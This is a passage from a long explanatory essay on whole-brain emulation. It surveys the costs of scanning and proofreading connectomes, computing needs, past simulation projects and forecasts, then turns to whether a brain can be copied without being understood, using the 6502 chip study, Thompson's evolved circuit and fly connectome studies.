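Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam electron microscopes would need roughly four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. This is a projection, since nobody has imaged a whole mouse brain in enough detail to trace its wiring. It comes from dividing the number of voxels by the microscope's sustained speed:

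5 × 10^17 voxels ÷ 200 million voxels a second = 2.5 billion seconds, or about 80 years

This speed is the highest that Zanichelli and colleagues consider realistic. At the lowest, 100 million voxels a second, the scan would take 160 microscope-years. They also say that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes, which is 200 to 250 microscope-years. The figure of 80 microscope-years is therefore optimistic even for a mouse.

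Multiplying the mouse figure by 2,400 gives about 190,000 microscope-years for a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite a separate estimate that a human scan would take 30,000 electron microscopes a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years. The table compares electron microscopy with LICONN, the light-microscope method that can trace every neuron in a small sample.

| Method | Mouse, microscope-years | Human, microscope-years |
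|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope | 80 | 190,000 |
| LICONN at the speed its developers demonstrated | 370 | 890,000 |
| LICONN's resolution at ExA-SPIM's speed (does not exist yet) | 7 | 16,000 |

The last row shows why expansion microscopy attracts so much interest. If somebody built such a microscope for the price of an ExA-SPIM, the 16,000 needed to scan a human brain in a year would cost $2.8–4 billion, while scaling up Wellcome's mouse imaging budget to a human brain gives $480–720 billion. But the lower figure covers only the microscopes, and each extra round of staining and imaging to label more molecules would add to the time.

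Proofreading also grows with volume. Even with PATHFINDER, proofreading a human brain would take about 9 million working years, so people could not check it the way they check a fly's brain. Schons calculates that for a connectome to cost $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to be about $10 for a mouse and $0.01 for a human. Proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, which is 100,000 times the human target. By comparison, the cost per neuron in small animals has fallen about 165-fold since the first worm connectome. Schons extrapolates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions, even with software doing nearly all the proofreading.

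### A model that behaves like the brain

A finished map would still lack most of the values that a model needs. Researchers can narrow down these values in a small fish by recording activity across most of its brain, but their microscopes cannot reach the deeper cells in a mouse brain.

The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, each measured twice a second, for a total of 2 million readings a second. Schons estimates that recording every neuron in a mouse brain would take 7,000 times as many, or 14 billion readings a second (70 million neurons, each measured 200 times). The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has roughly doubled every five years, and has grown faster since optical methods spread. At the slower rate, recordings would reach the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain in about 30 years and the 86 billion of a human brain in about 80. But physical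 limits may well end the trend before then, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible.

For mammals, modellers would therefore have to work out what neurons do from their structure and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2021 study that offers some evidence that this is possible. Researchers measured the strength of connections in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength. The plan is to learn many such relationships in animals where researchers can measure both structure and activity, then apply them to larger brains. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and suggests that studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data it needs.

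Even if the plan works, a copy that forms new memories will also need the missing learning rules.

Critics of emulation often point out that even the worm still has no complete working model. Schons blames a lack of data rather than computing power, noting that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons while it is held still and less than a third while it crawls, because its head swings too quickly and its body bends too much for software to keep track of the cells. This explanation is fair, but the mouse poses a harder problem. Better microscopes and software could make it possible to track the neurons of a moving worm, but nobody knows how to see every cell in a living mouse's brain.

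### Enough computing power

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations a second, depending on the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues say the requirement is still radically uncertain for the same reason. Schons estimates that a human emulation using the simplest neuron models would take about 10^19 operations a second and 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI), compared with about 20 GPUs for a mouse. AI companies already run clusters of more than 20,000 GPUs.

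Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. Cortical neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program that updates synapses only when a spike arrives can skip most of the calculations. It still has to store every synapse. The human neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, has about 164 trillion of them. At 16 bytes each, they take up 2.6 petabytes. Synapses that can learn need perhaps twice as much, because the program also has to keep track of their recent activity. That gives a range of roughly 3 to 5 petabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the number of chips is

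3 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 37,500

5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 62,500

Twenty thousand such chips hold only 1.6 petabytes. That is within Schons's estimate of 1 to 3 petabytes for the simplest neurons, but a model that learns would have to be shrunk to fit. The modeller could store some numbers less precisely and delete the weakest synapses. Even if this reduced the data to 2 petabytes, the model would need 25,000 chips. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still behaves correctly after losing a large share of its synapses. Newer chips hold 288 gigabytes each, so 10,000 to 17,000 of them could store the full 3 to 5 petabytes.

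The chips also have to exchange spikes. Over the past two decades, processing speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold every two years. In a large simulation, GPUs therefore spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

### The largest simulations

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a network of 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired.

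The network has as many neurons as a human brain and is based on scans of one researcher's brain, but it is not a copy of that brain. The MRI scans divided the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, each with about two million neurons on average. The team used the scans to estimate how many neurons each cube contained and how likely cubes were to be connected. The program then generated individual connections to match those estimates, so the same scans could have produced countless other networks. Each neuron also had only about 600 synapses on average, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few.

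The team adjusted the network until its activity resembled the person's fMRI recordings. The correlation was 0.75 across the cortex and above 0.98 in the regions that received the input. Since fMRI averages over huge numbers of neurons, a good match is only weak evidence that any single neuron behaves correctly.

In 2025, a more detailed simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its developers, who included researchers at the Allen Institute, used data on cell types and long-range connections between regions, collected from many mice. The model therefore represents a typical mouse cortex rather than a particular mouse's. It also leaves out most of the brain's neurons, including those of the cerebellum.

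### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two earlier projects set out to simulate brains before anyone could map them. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 to build detailed digital models of the rodent brain. In 2009 he said a model of the human brain was possible within ten years.

Blue Brain's most recent major model, released in 2024, covers part of a rat's cortex and has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The team generated realistic neuron shapes and placed them in a virtual volume. Software connected neurons wherever their branches came close, then removed connections until the density of synapses matched measurements. The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of a living rat, and the researchers could reproduce some laboratory experiments in it.

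The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a brain is realistically connected only "in the statistical sense". As with the fly models, matching activity does not prove that the mechanism is right. Blue Brain's more lasting contribution was its software and its methods for combining data from many experiments, which later models of the mouse cortex built on.

The Human Brain Project, which Markram helped found, was far larger. The European Union supported it from 2013 to 2023, and it cost about €600 million. Its best-known early aim was to simulate a human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow approach and its management, and the project then moved away from that aim. It produced detailed atlases of the human brain and EBRAINS, a shared platform for data and simulation tools, but no simulated human brain. This failure is a good reason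 to distrust confident dates, though it does not show that emulation is impossible. In 2013 there was no connectome of even an adult fly, so the project lacked the data that today's forecasts depend on.

### What forecasters expect

Schons thinks researchers could emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval fish, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says costs could be ten times higher. In the same essay, he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost $100 billion, which seems hard to reconcile with a human emulation costing tens of billions unless scanning becomes much cheaper.

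In a summary of the report, Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious about dates. They suggest that governments, philanthropists and companies could form a coalition for human emulation, on the scale of the Human Genome Project, "in about a decade or more", with a budget of at least $10 billion. The Allen Institute, where one of the report's authors works, says a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

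Other neuroscientists expect it to take much longer. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them for *What are memories made of?*, and the median forecasts were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The median forecast for a worm is around when Schons expects the first human emulation.

Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, is at the other extreme and aims to emulate a mouse within two years.

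| Forecaster | Mouse | Human | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | 2030s, or ten years later | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A generic brain that behaves like a real one, without a particular individual's memories |
| Allen Institute | No date | A few decades away | A model that behaves as a brain does, and for the same reasons |
| Surveyed neuroscientists (median) | 2065 | 2125 | Probably a copy that keeps its memories, since the survey was about memory |
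| Eon Systems | About 2028 | No date | Unclear, but the company called its virtual fly an upload |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an emulation. Schons expects the first ones to combine data from many individuals, because no single animal will provide enough. He considers copying a particular person, including their memories, a further and more speculative step, and gives no date for it.

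Eon can meet its target only by a loose standard of emulation. To finish the imaging alone in two years, the company would need 40 of the fastest electron microscopes running continuously from the first day, and it would then have no time to trace the neurons or build the model. A virtual mouse with estimated wiring and separately trained movements could appear much sooner, as the virtual fly did, but it would not meet the definition of a minimal brain emulation, which requires an accurate connectome.

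### How much could AI speed up the work?

AI already does most of the tracing and is taking over much of the proofreading. It could also help design experiments, choose which neurons to record, and fit models to the results. Schons expects "extraordinary acceleration" in some parts of the work but doubts that it will carry over to the whole project, which consists of dozens of interdependent steps.

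By Wellcome's estimate for a mouse brain, the cost would fall by more than 95% if AI made tracing and proofreading instant and free. Imaging the brain would still take five of the 17 years, though, so the project would be only about 3.4 times as fast. More microscopes would shorten the imaging, and AI might help engineers design better ones, but people or robots would still have to build and run them.

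Other physical steps are harder to speed up with money. Fixatives and stains soak into tissue at a speed set by chemistry, and one protocol for expanding a thin slice of brain takes four to five days from fixation to imaging. Laboratories can process many pieces at once, but a human brain cut into cubic millimetres would yield 1.2 million pieces. To finish in a year, technicians would have to start about 3,300 a day. Careless handling could destroy irreplaceable tissue, so they would want to practise on whole mouse brains first.

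Testing also takes time. To find out whether a copied mouse learns over several months as a real one does, researchers have to observe real mice for several months, even if a fast computer could run the copy through the same period in less time. AI could reduce the number of tests by choosing the most informative ones, but it could not replace them all, because the missing facts about neurons have to come from experiments on real neurons.

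### Why general AI will probably come first

Most people who forecast both technologies expect general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work, to arrive before a human emulation. One reason is that AI developers do not have to measure a brain. They can train a network on existing text and other data, test a change by running the network, and try again within days. A team that leaves an important molecule out of a brain scan may need a new brain and several more years.

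Money is another reason. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the world has spent about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past two decades, most of it in small grants for other purposes. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. AI products also earn money at every stage of their development, whereas an unfinished mouse connectome is useful mainly to scientists.

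The order could change if governments stopped the development of more capable AI for long enough, or if AI progress stalled for decades while funding for emulation grew. Emulation would still require the scans and experiments in either case.

If general AI comes first, the dates in the table could be too late, since most of them assume that people will do much of the research. A human emulation would still take time, because somebody would have to build thousands of microscopes, test the whole procedure on animals, and then scan a human brain. The scan alone would take a year, even with 16,000 microscopes of a kind that does not yet exist.

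## Can a brain be copied without being understood?

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan for emulation relies on copying the brain's parts and connections correctly, without needing to explain how the brain thinks. Similarly, a clerk who knows no Greek can copy a page of Greek letter by letter, and a Greek reader can read the copy.

Copying a brain would still require knowing which of its physical details matter. The roadmap assumes that scientists can understand the brain's components well enough to simulate them accurately.

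### Marr's three levels

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) uses a scheme from the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio to distinguish three things a person can know about a system. The right-hand column applies the scheme to a circuit that adds numbers.

| Level | Question | Answer for an adding circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Finding the sum of two numbers |
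| Algorithmic | What method does it use? | Adding binary digits column by column and carrying |
| Implementation | What machinery carries out the method? | Transistors that form logic gates |

Someone who copies this circuit transistor by transistor has to learn about its machinery, but can build a working adder without learning its method or even that it adds. The copy still uses the right method because the method follows from the machinery. An engineering student could probably work out the method by tracing the few transistors that add one column. It is much less clear that anyone could do this for thousands of transistors or billions of neurons.

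Marr doubted that studying the brain's machinery alone would explain how it works. Pocket's *How brain scientists forgot that brains have owners* quotes his 1982 remark that explaining perception by neurons alone is like explaining a bird's flight by feathers alone. This is not an objection to copying a brain, since a builder who exactly reproduced a bird's every feather, muscle and bone would have a bird that flies, even without a theory of lift.

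### A chip with a complete map

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists shooting many identical radios with metal particles at close range and noting which damaged parts went with which faults. He argued that someone who understands a radio can repair it, but that a long list of such faults might not enable a biologist to do so.

Jonas and Kording turned the joke into an experiment on a more complicated device that engineers also understand completely, the MOS 6502. This 1970s processor ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had already copied it by a procedure much like connectomics. The group dissolved the chips' packaging in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and traced the wiring with software and manual labelling to map 3,510 transistors.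 The photographs did not capture one layer of the chip, so the group inferred another 1,018 transistors from the surrounding circuits.

The resulting simulation tracks the voltage on every wire and runs the original games. Jonas and Kording recorded ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play and had no joystick, so the recordings mostly show the games starting up.

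So the copy worked. Jonas and Kording then asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience, applied to this copy, would produce the explanation that engineering students learn. In that explanation, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and either changes one of its registers (small stores for the numbers in use) or sends something to the outside world. Then it fetches the next instruction. Each step has its own circuits, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

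### The Donkey Kong transistor

In neuroscience, ablation means switching off part of a brain to see what changes. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time by locking each in the "on" state, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
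| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Disabling some of the 186 transistors stopped only Donkey Kong, although these transistors do simple jobs that any game can use, such as helping to add two binary digits. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that they are Donkey Kong transistors, just as neuroscientists sometimes assign a behaviour to a brain area because damage there abolishes it. But if disabling a transistor spoils the carry from a particular column, only the games that need that carry before their first frame will fail to start. Changing one number in Space Invaders might make it need the same transistor. The 1,565 transistors that had no effect when disabled are not necessarily useless, since a game could need them a minute later.

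The ablation result is correct, because Donkey Kong does not start without the transistor, but the transistor's label is wrong. This matters for emulation because ablation is also a good way to test a copy. Researchers could silence every neuron in turn, find the same effect in the model as in the animal each time, and still be wrong about what many of the neurons do.

### What the other methods found

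Jonas and Kording tried six more kinds of analysis, all of them common in neuroscience.

| Analysis | What it found in the chip | What was missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors into types by their connections | Several types, such as transistors that store a digital state | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Tuning curves, which relate a transistor's switching to the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A few transistors with strong preferences | None of the five examples shown is directly involved in setting brightness |
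| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination across the group, as in brains | Any account of what the group computes |
| Average activity of whole regions | Rhythms that resemble brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which asks whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic | In Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction |
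| Summarising all the activity as six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes information |

Several of these findings are correct. The chip does have a clock, and the registers do affect the accumulator. But Jonas and Kording could tell the correct findings from the misleading ones only because they already knew how the chip works. For instance, they identified the clock pattern by comparing the six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew.

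Misleading tuning curves are a particular problem because neuroscientists rely on them so much. A transistor may switch more often when the screen is bright only because the game is then at a stage that uses that transistor more. A neuron's response to bright light can be just as indirect.

The simulation supplied every transistor's state at every moment, so a shortage of data cannot explain these failures. Jonas and Kording conclude that more data would not be enough to understand the brain either. They do not consider connectomes useless, however, and point out that the simulation could not have been built without the chip's wiring map.

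### Is a brain like a chip?

Neuroscientists disagreed about the study from the start. When Jonas presented it at a workshop, some listeners said they had thought of the same idea years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*.

One good objection is that a processor runs whatever software somebody loads into it. Donkey Kong and Pitfall are different programs, stored in a separate memory, and the chip's wiring is the same for both, so anyone who looks for Donkey Kong in the wiring will fail. A brain may have no such division between wiring and software. As far as neuroscientists can tell, an animal's skills and memories depend largely on the connections between its neurons, so removing particular neurons can remove a particular ability. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammal's brain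 has far more specialised parts than the chip, and that silencing one neuron in a worm or a fly can have a marked effect. For example, the fly's motor neuron MN9 lifts the proboscis.

This objection weakens the ablation result more than it weakens the other results. It does not explain why a chip with one kind of part and no biology produced rhythms and correlations so much like a brain's. If two different systems produce similar statistics, the statistics alone cannot show how either works.

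In most other respects, the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain. It is small and deterministic, its transistors have only three terminals each, and the experimenters could do anything they liked to it. A human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, which behave partly at random.

Jonas and Kording also blame their choice of tasks. Starting a video game uses many functions of the chip at once. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, ablation could have picked out the circuits for that operation. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, because the researchers could then have searched for one. Neuroscientists can't program a mouse to repeat one operation, and even a simple laboratory task requires it to see, pay attention, decide and move. Their methods might still work better on a brain than they did on the chip if somebody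 found a narrow enough task or guessed correctly what to look for.

### Testing the methods on artificial networks

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes artificial networks as a different test case. They resemble brains more than a processor does. Their units add up weighted inputs, they spread information over many units, and they acquire their abilities through training. Some networks trained to recognise objects even predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Experimenters can also record and alter everything inside an artificial network.

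Unlike the chip, a trained network has no known right answer to check a method against. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may steer towards it without noticing. Researchers would instead take the explanation a method produces, derive a prediction that should hold only if the explanation is true, and test it on the network. This is stricter than asking whether the explanation sounds right, but a wrong explanation can pass a few such tests, so devices with a known answer, like the chip, remain useful too.

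Work on artificial networks has already cast doubt on the long-held assumption behind a popular method in neuroscience, that a neuron with a sharp preference for one stimulus is important for processing it. Sharply tuned units mattered much less for the networks' performance than this assumption implies, and strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance.

Lindsay warns that it is easy to find convincing stories in complicated data. Starbuck (2004) gives an example from management research in *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World*. In 1966 he spent a couple of weeks working out why the results of a business game differed from his expectations, and developed a complete and logical theory. He then discovered that his assistant had left out two minus signs, so the theory explained an error in the data.

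### A circuit that nobody designed

Unlike brains, the 6502 had designers, who divided it into modules and gave each a purpose. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, produced a small electronic circuit by a procedure closer to evolution than to design. The circuit's task, described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996), was to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000.

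Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of a reconfigurable chip, on which 1,800 bits determine what each cell does and which neighbours it takes input from. A program loaded each of 50 random settings onto the real chip, played the two tones, and scored how much the output voltage differed between them. It then formed the next generation by keeping the best setting and adding altered combinations of the high scorers. After about 4,100 generations, the output was a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

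Thompson's circuit had no clock or other timing component, which a human designer would normally have used. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while even the faster tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds per cycle. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed as many as he could at constant values without harming performance, which left 32. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

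In later tests, the circuit worked less well on another chip of the same model, and warming or cooling it shifted the frequencies it could separate. Neither a simulation based on its logic diagram nor a version made from separate components worked. Engineers eventually explained how most of the circuit turned a tiny difference in timing into a steady output, but not the physical effect that registered how long each pulse had lasted. They could still tell that a sudden failure after long use was very unlikely, because every cycle of the input returned the circuit to the same stable logic state.

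For emulation, the failed simulation matters at least as much as the missing explanation. A copy of the 6502's wiring works because the chip's designers followed rules that keep small voltage differences from affecting the result, a property the roadmap calls scale separation. Thompson's circuit, a product of selection, lacked this property, so a copy of its wiring left out something essential. Brains are also products of selection and could depend on physical effects that no connectome shows, but they are probably less fragile than Thompson's circuit. That circuit only had to work on one chip, whereas brains have to work in many individuals, with noisy neurons, and after some damage.

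### Bonini's paradox

Even a copy that includes everything that matters may be too complicated to explain anything. In the early 1960s Charles Bonini, a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, wrote a simulation of a business firm that decided how much to produce and what prices to charge. He could simulate many years quickly and change both the firm and its market. Yet he admitted in his dissertation that he could not fully explain why the simulated firm behaved as it did. Starbuck, a fellow student, called the general problem Bonini's paradox. As a model becomes more realistic, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as hard to understand as the real thing.

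People may not understand an emulation, even though it is about as realistic as a model can be. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) discusses a criterion from physics, that people understand a theory if they can tell roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. The fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues meets this criterion for a single connection, since anyone can learn roughly how many synapses it takes for one spike to make a resting neuron fire. The model mostly fails it for the whole brain. The researchers had to run the model to find out that the Ir94e taste neurons suppress feeding, which surprised them.

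Chirimuuta argues that accuracy and understanding no longer go together in neuroscience. For nearly three decades, programs that read intended arm movements from the brain used a simple rule. The rule was based on the assumptions that a neuron's firing rate varies as the cosine of the angle between the intended direction and the neuron's preferred one, and that the preferred directions are spread evenly. Neuroscientists now believe both assumptions are false, but the rule was easy to understand and worked surprisingly well. Newer programs predict movements more accurately, but it is harder to say what they reveal about the brain.

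Bonini's paradox is a tendency rather than a contradiction. A detailed model is hard to understand if a person has to keep every detail in mind, but it can also help people find a simpler model, if one exists. They can guess a rule of thumb, test it against the full model thousands of times, and learn where it fails.

### Understanding the recipe instead of the result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suspect that there may be no compact explanation of a whole brain. A person can define and train an image-recognition network in fewer than 100 lines of code, and students understand that code. Training then produces millions of weights that nobody can explain in the same way. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people understand such a network best through its goal, architecture and learning rule.

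Lillicrap and Kording's argument is about whether a network can be compressed into a short description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go players have written instruction books for centuries without finding a short set of rules for perfect play. A network that recognises everyday objects has to contain many separate facts about them. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a short description would have to leave most of them out. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks for one standard image test below about 100,000 values, and even the compressed versions were unreadable.

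They expect brains to have the same problem. The human genome contains at most 6 billion bits, and the neocortex alone has about 164 trillion synapses, or some 27,000 for every bit, so the genome can't list each connection. It can only contain rules for growth and learning, which may be short enough for people to understand. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. But each neuron may be unique, and experiences from early life may still affect it.

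If this is right, emulation researchers are collecting the least understandable part of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording advise connectome researchers to study large-scale anatomy and recurring circuit patterns, which genes probably specify, instead of exact connections, which probably form through learning. An emulation needs the exact connections as well as the learning rules.

Lindsay replies that a trained network should have some description shorter than a list of all its weights, even if nobody can guarantee a satisfying one. Researchers have made progress toward such descriptions since 2019, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes a field with many interesting results and little agreement on basic concepts.

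Knowing the recipe also leaves important questions unanswered. The 50 versions of Lappalainen and colleagues' fly model came from the same recipe, but their T4c cells preferred different directions of motion, so finding out what a particular version did required examining that version. Two people likewise share most of their anatomy and learning rules but can hold opposite beliefs.

### Does building a copy force people to understand it?

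Some critics argue, against Sandberg and Bostrom, that the builders have to supply whatever a scan leaves out and may be unable to do that correctly without knowing how the brain works. Koene's complaint that the 2007 workshop's white paper had skipped the problem of identifying an unknown system lends support to this argument.

The fly models partly support this view. Minnick and colleagues could tell that their model of the smell circuit was wrong because biologists knew that an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, but the model activated 68%. They could repair the escape response because biologists knew about the electrical synapses that the map had missed. For most of the human brain, nobody has comparable facts to check a model against.

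But to make these repairs, the modellers only needed to know what should happen and which parts were missing. They did not need a theory of how the fly recognises smells or decides to escape. Similarly, the Visual6502 group did not need to know anything about Donkey Kong to infer the 1,018 hidden transistors. These are standard components that hold a wire at a high voltage unless something else pulls it down, and recognising where they belong takes some knowledge of small circuits.

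Modellers can also use training to fill the gaps, as Lappalainen and colleagues did. In Marr's terms, they supplied the problem (estimating motion) and much of the machinery (the wiring), then used training to find a method. This takes less understanding, but it can produce a network that does the task in the wrong way, as happened in the versions with reversed T4c cells. To find such errors, modellers need recordings from the animal and some idea of which differences matter.

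Extra detail can replace understanding to some extent. According to the roadmap, the first emulations may need more detail than later ones because their builders will not yet know what they can leave out. Relying on this is risky, as Thompson's circuit shows. Its investigators knew every connection and tried adding time delays and stray electrical effects to their simulation, but the simulation never worked because they did not know which physical effect was missing.

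Building an emulation would require understanding a brain's components, but not how they produce a thought. By Lillicrap and Kording's standard, the builders of an emulation that learns as the original did would still have achieved a great deal, because they would need the right architecture and learning rules. They would know in general how a brain acquires beliefs, but to find out what this particular brain believes, they might still have to run the emulation and ask it.

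## What can be worked out from a complete wiring diagram?

Connectomes have helped researchers explain how several small circuits work, most of them in the fruit fly. Usually, researchers already knew from recordings or theory what the circuit was for, and they used the connectome to work out how its neurons did it. Predicting an unknown function from a connectome is harder, and researchers have succeeded only a few times so far.

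### The fly's compass

A walking fly keeps track of which way it is facing with about 50 neurons, arranged around a doughnut-shaped part of the brain so that each covers one wedge of the ring. At any moment, the neurons in one stretch of the ring fire much more than the rest, and when the fly turns, this bump of activity moves round the ring like a compass needle. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) reported it in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, after recording the neurons while flies walked on a ball. The bump followed visual landmarks if there were any. In the dark it followed the fly's turns, although it gradually drifted, and it stayed in place for a while when the fly stood still.

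Theorists had described such a circuit in the 1990s to explain rat neurons that fire when the head points in a particular direction. In their model, called a ring attractor, neurons for similar headings excite one another, so a bump of activity sustains itself. Inhibition silences the rest of the ring, so only one bump remains. The model also needs two sets of neurons that copy the bump to a slightly shifted position, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. When the animal turns, one set fires more than the other and pushes the bump round.

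The fly's wiring fits this model closely. The compass neurons send their output to a second region, where they excite neurons that project back to the ring about an eighth of a turn away. Neurons in one half of that region shift the signal clockwise and those in the other half shift it anticlockwise, and turning makes one half more active than the other. Other neurons in the second region supply the inhibition, which is strongest for headings roughly opposite the current one.

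Anatomists could see the shifted projections under light microscopes before anyone had a connectome. The connectome confirmed which neurons connect to each other and how many synapses they make. This was strong evidence that the fly uses this mechanism, but the idea came from theory, and recordings had shown that these neurons track heading. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, points out that physiologists had likewise identified the fly's circuits for detecting motion and for signalling reward and punishment before the wiring explained how they work.

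### Predicting what unrecorded neurons respond to

Seung wanted a stricter test, in which the prediction comes before the recording. Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024), in *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, took a similar approach to the visual signals flies use to navigate. Each of the fly's two optic lobes, which process signals from the eyes, contains about 40,000 neurons. These neurons include more than 200 types found only in the optic lobes, and physiologists have recorded the visual responses of fewer than a fifth of those types.

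Seung chose three related cell types, together called Dm3, whose activity nobody had recorded. They get most of their visual input from Tm1 cells. Each facet of the eye has one Tm1 cell, and recordings had shown that each of these cells responds to a spot about one facet wide. By noting which Tm1 cells contact a given Dm3 cell, and through how many synapses, Seung could draw the part of the scene that should excite it.

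The Tm1 inputs to each Dm3 cell formed a narrow strip, typically about four times as long as it was wide. The strips had three orientations, one for each Dm3 type. A dark bar along a strip would excite all of that cell's Tm1 inputs at once, whereas a bar across it would excite only a few. Seung therefore predicted that each Dm3 type detects edges or bars at one orientation. Three TmY types also had elongated input areas.

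The connections between these cells resemble a scheme that theorists proposed for the mammalian visual cortex more than 50 years ago, in which neurons for one orientation inhibit neurons for the perpendicular one. The map showed how the cell types connect and that each input area is a strip, but Seung needed the earlier Tm1 recordings to know what each point on the strip responds to.

One part of the prediction already has some support. A cell type called LC15 receives input from all three TmY types, so it should respond to bars at any orientation, and recordings show that it does. Seung knew about those recordings, so the match is a consistency check rather than a successful forecast.

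Liew, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, presented bars to a spiking model of the whole fly brain. The simulated Dm3 and TmY cells did prefer particular orientations. In the neurons they analysed, the preferred orientation differed from the direction of the neuron's input area by 13.7 degrees on average, compared with 45 degrees for random guesses. This shows that Seung's reasoning still works when all the neurons interact. It is weak evidence about living flies, because the simulation uses a map of the same brain. Experimenters have directly recorded orientation tuning only in the fly's T4 and T5 neurons, most of which hardly fired in the simulation, probably because the bars did not move.

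### A circuit for walking

A fly can walk without its head, so its nerve cord must be able to produce the rhythm of stepping without the brain. A circuit that turns steady input into rhythmic output is called a central pattern generator. Until recently, nobody had identified one for walking in any animal, and the neurobiologist John Tuthill had begun to doubt that one existed. His laboratory and Bing Wen Brunton's then searched for one in a fly connectome. *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2025) describes the circuit they identified in simulations.

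They simulated 4,604 neurons that control the front legs of a male fly. Some neurons in the nerve cord do not spike, so the model tracks each neuron's firing rate r:

τ × dr/dt = −r + F(I + b × the sum of w × r_sender)

Here I is any input from the experimenter, w is the number of synapses from each sending neuron (negative if that neuron is inhibitory), and b is the same constant for every connection. The function F is zero below a threshold, then rises and levels off at a maximum rate. Each neuron's threshold, maximum rate, time constant τ and gain (how steeply F rises) are unknown, for a total of 18,416 values. Pugliese and colleagues drew these values at random from plausible ranges instead of fitting them, ran the model many times, and looked for results that did not depend on the draw.

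Of the 933 excitatory neurons that carry commands down from the brain, only 37 produced a clear rhythm in the leg motor neurons when given steady input. One of the best was DNg100, which earlier experiments had shown could make headless flies walk.

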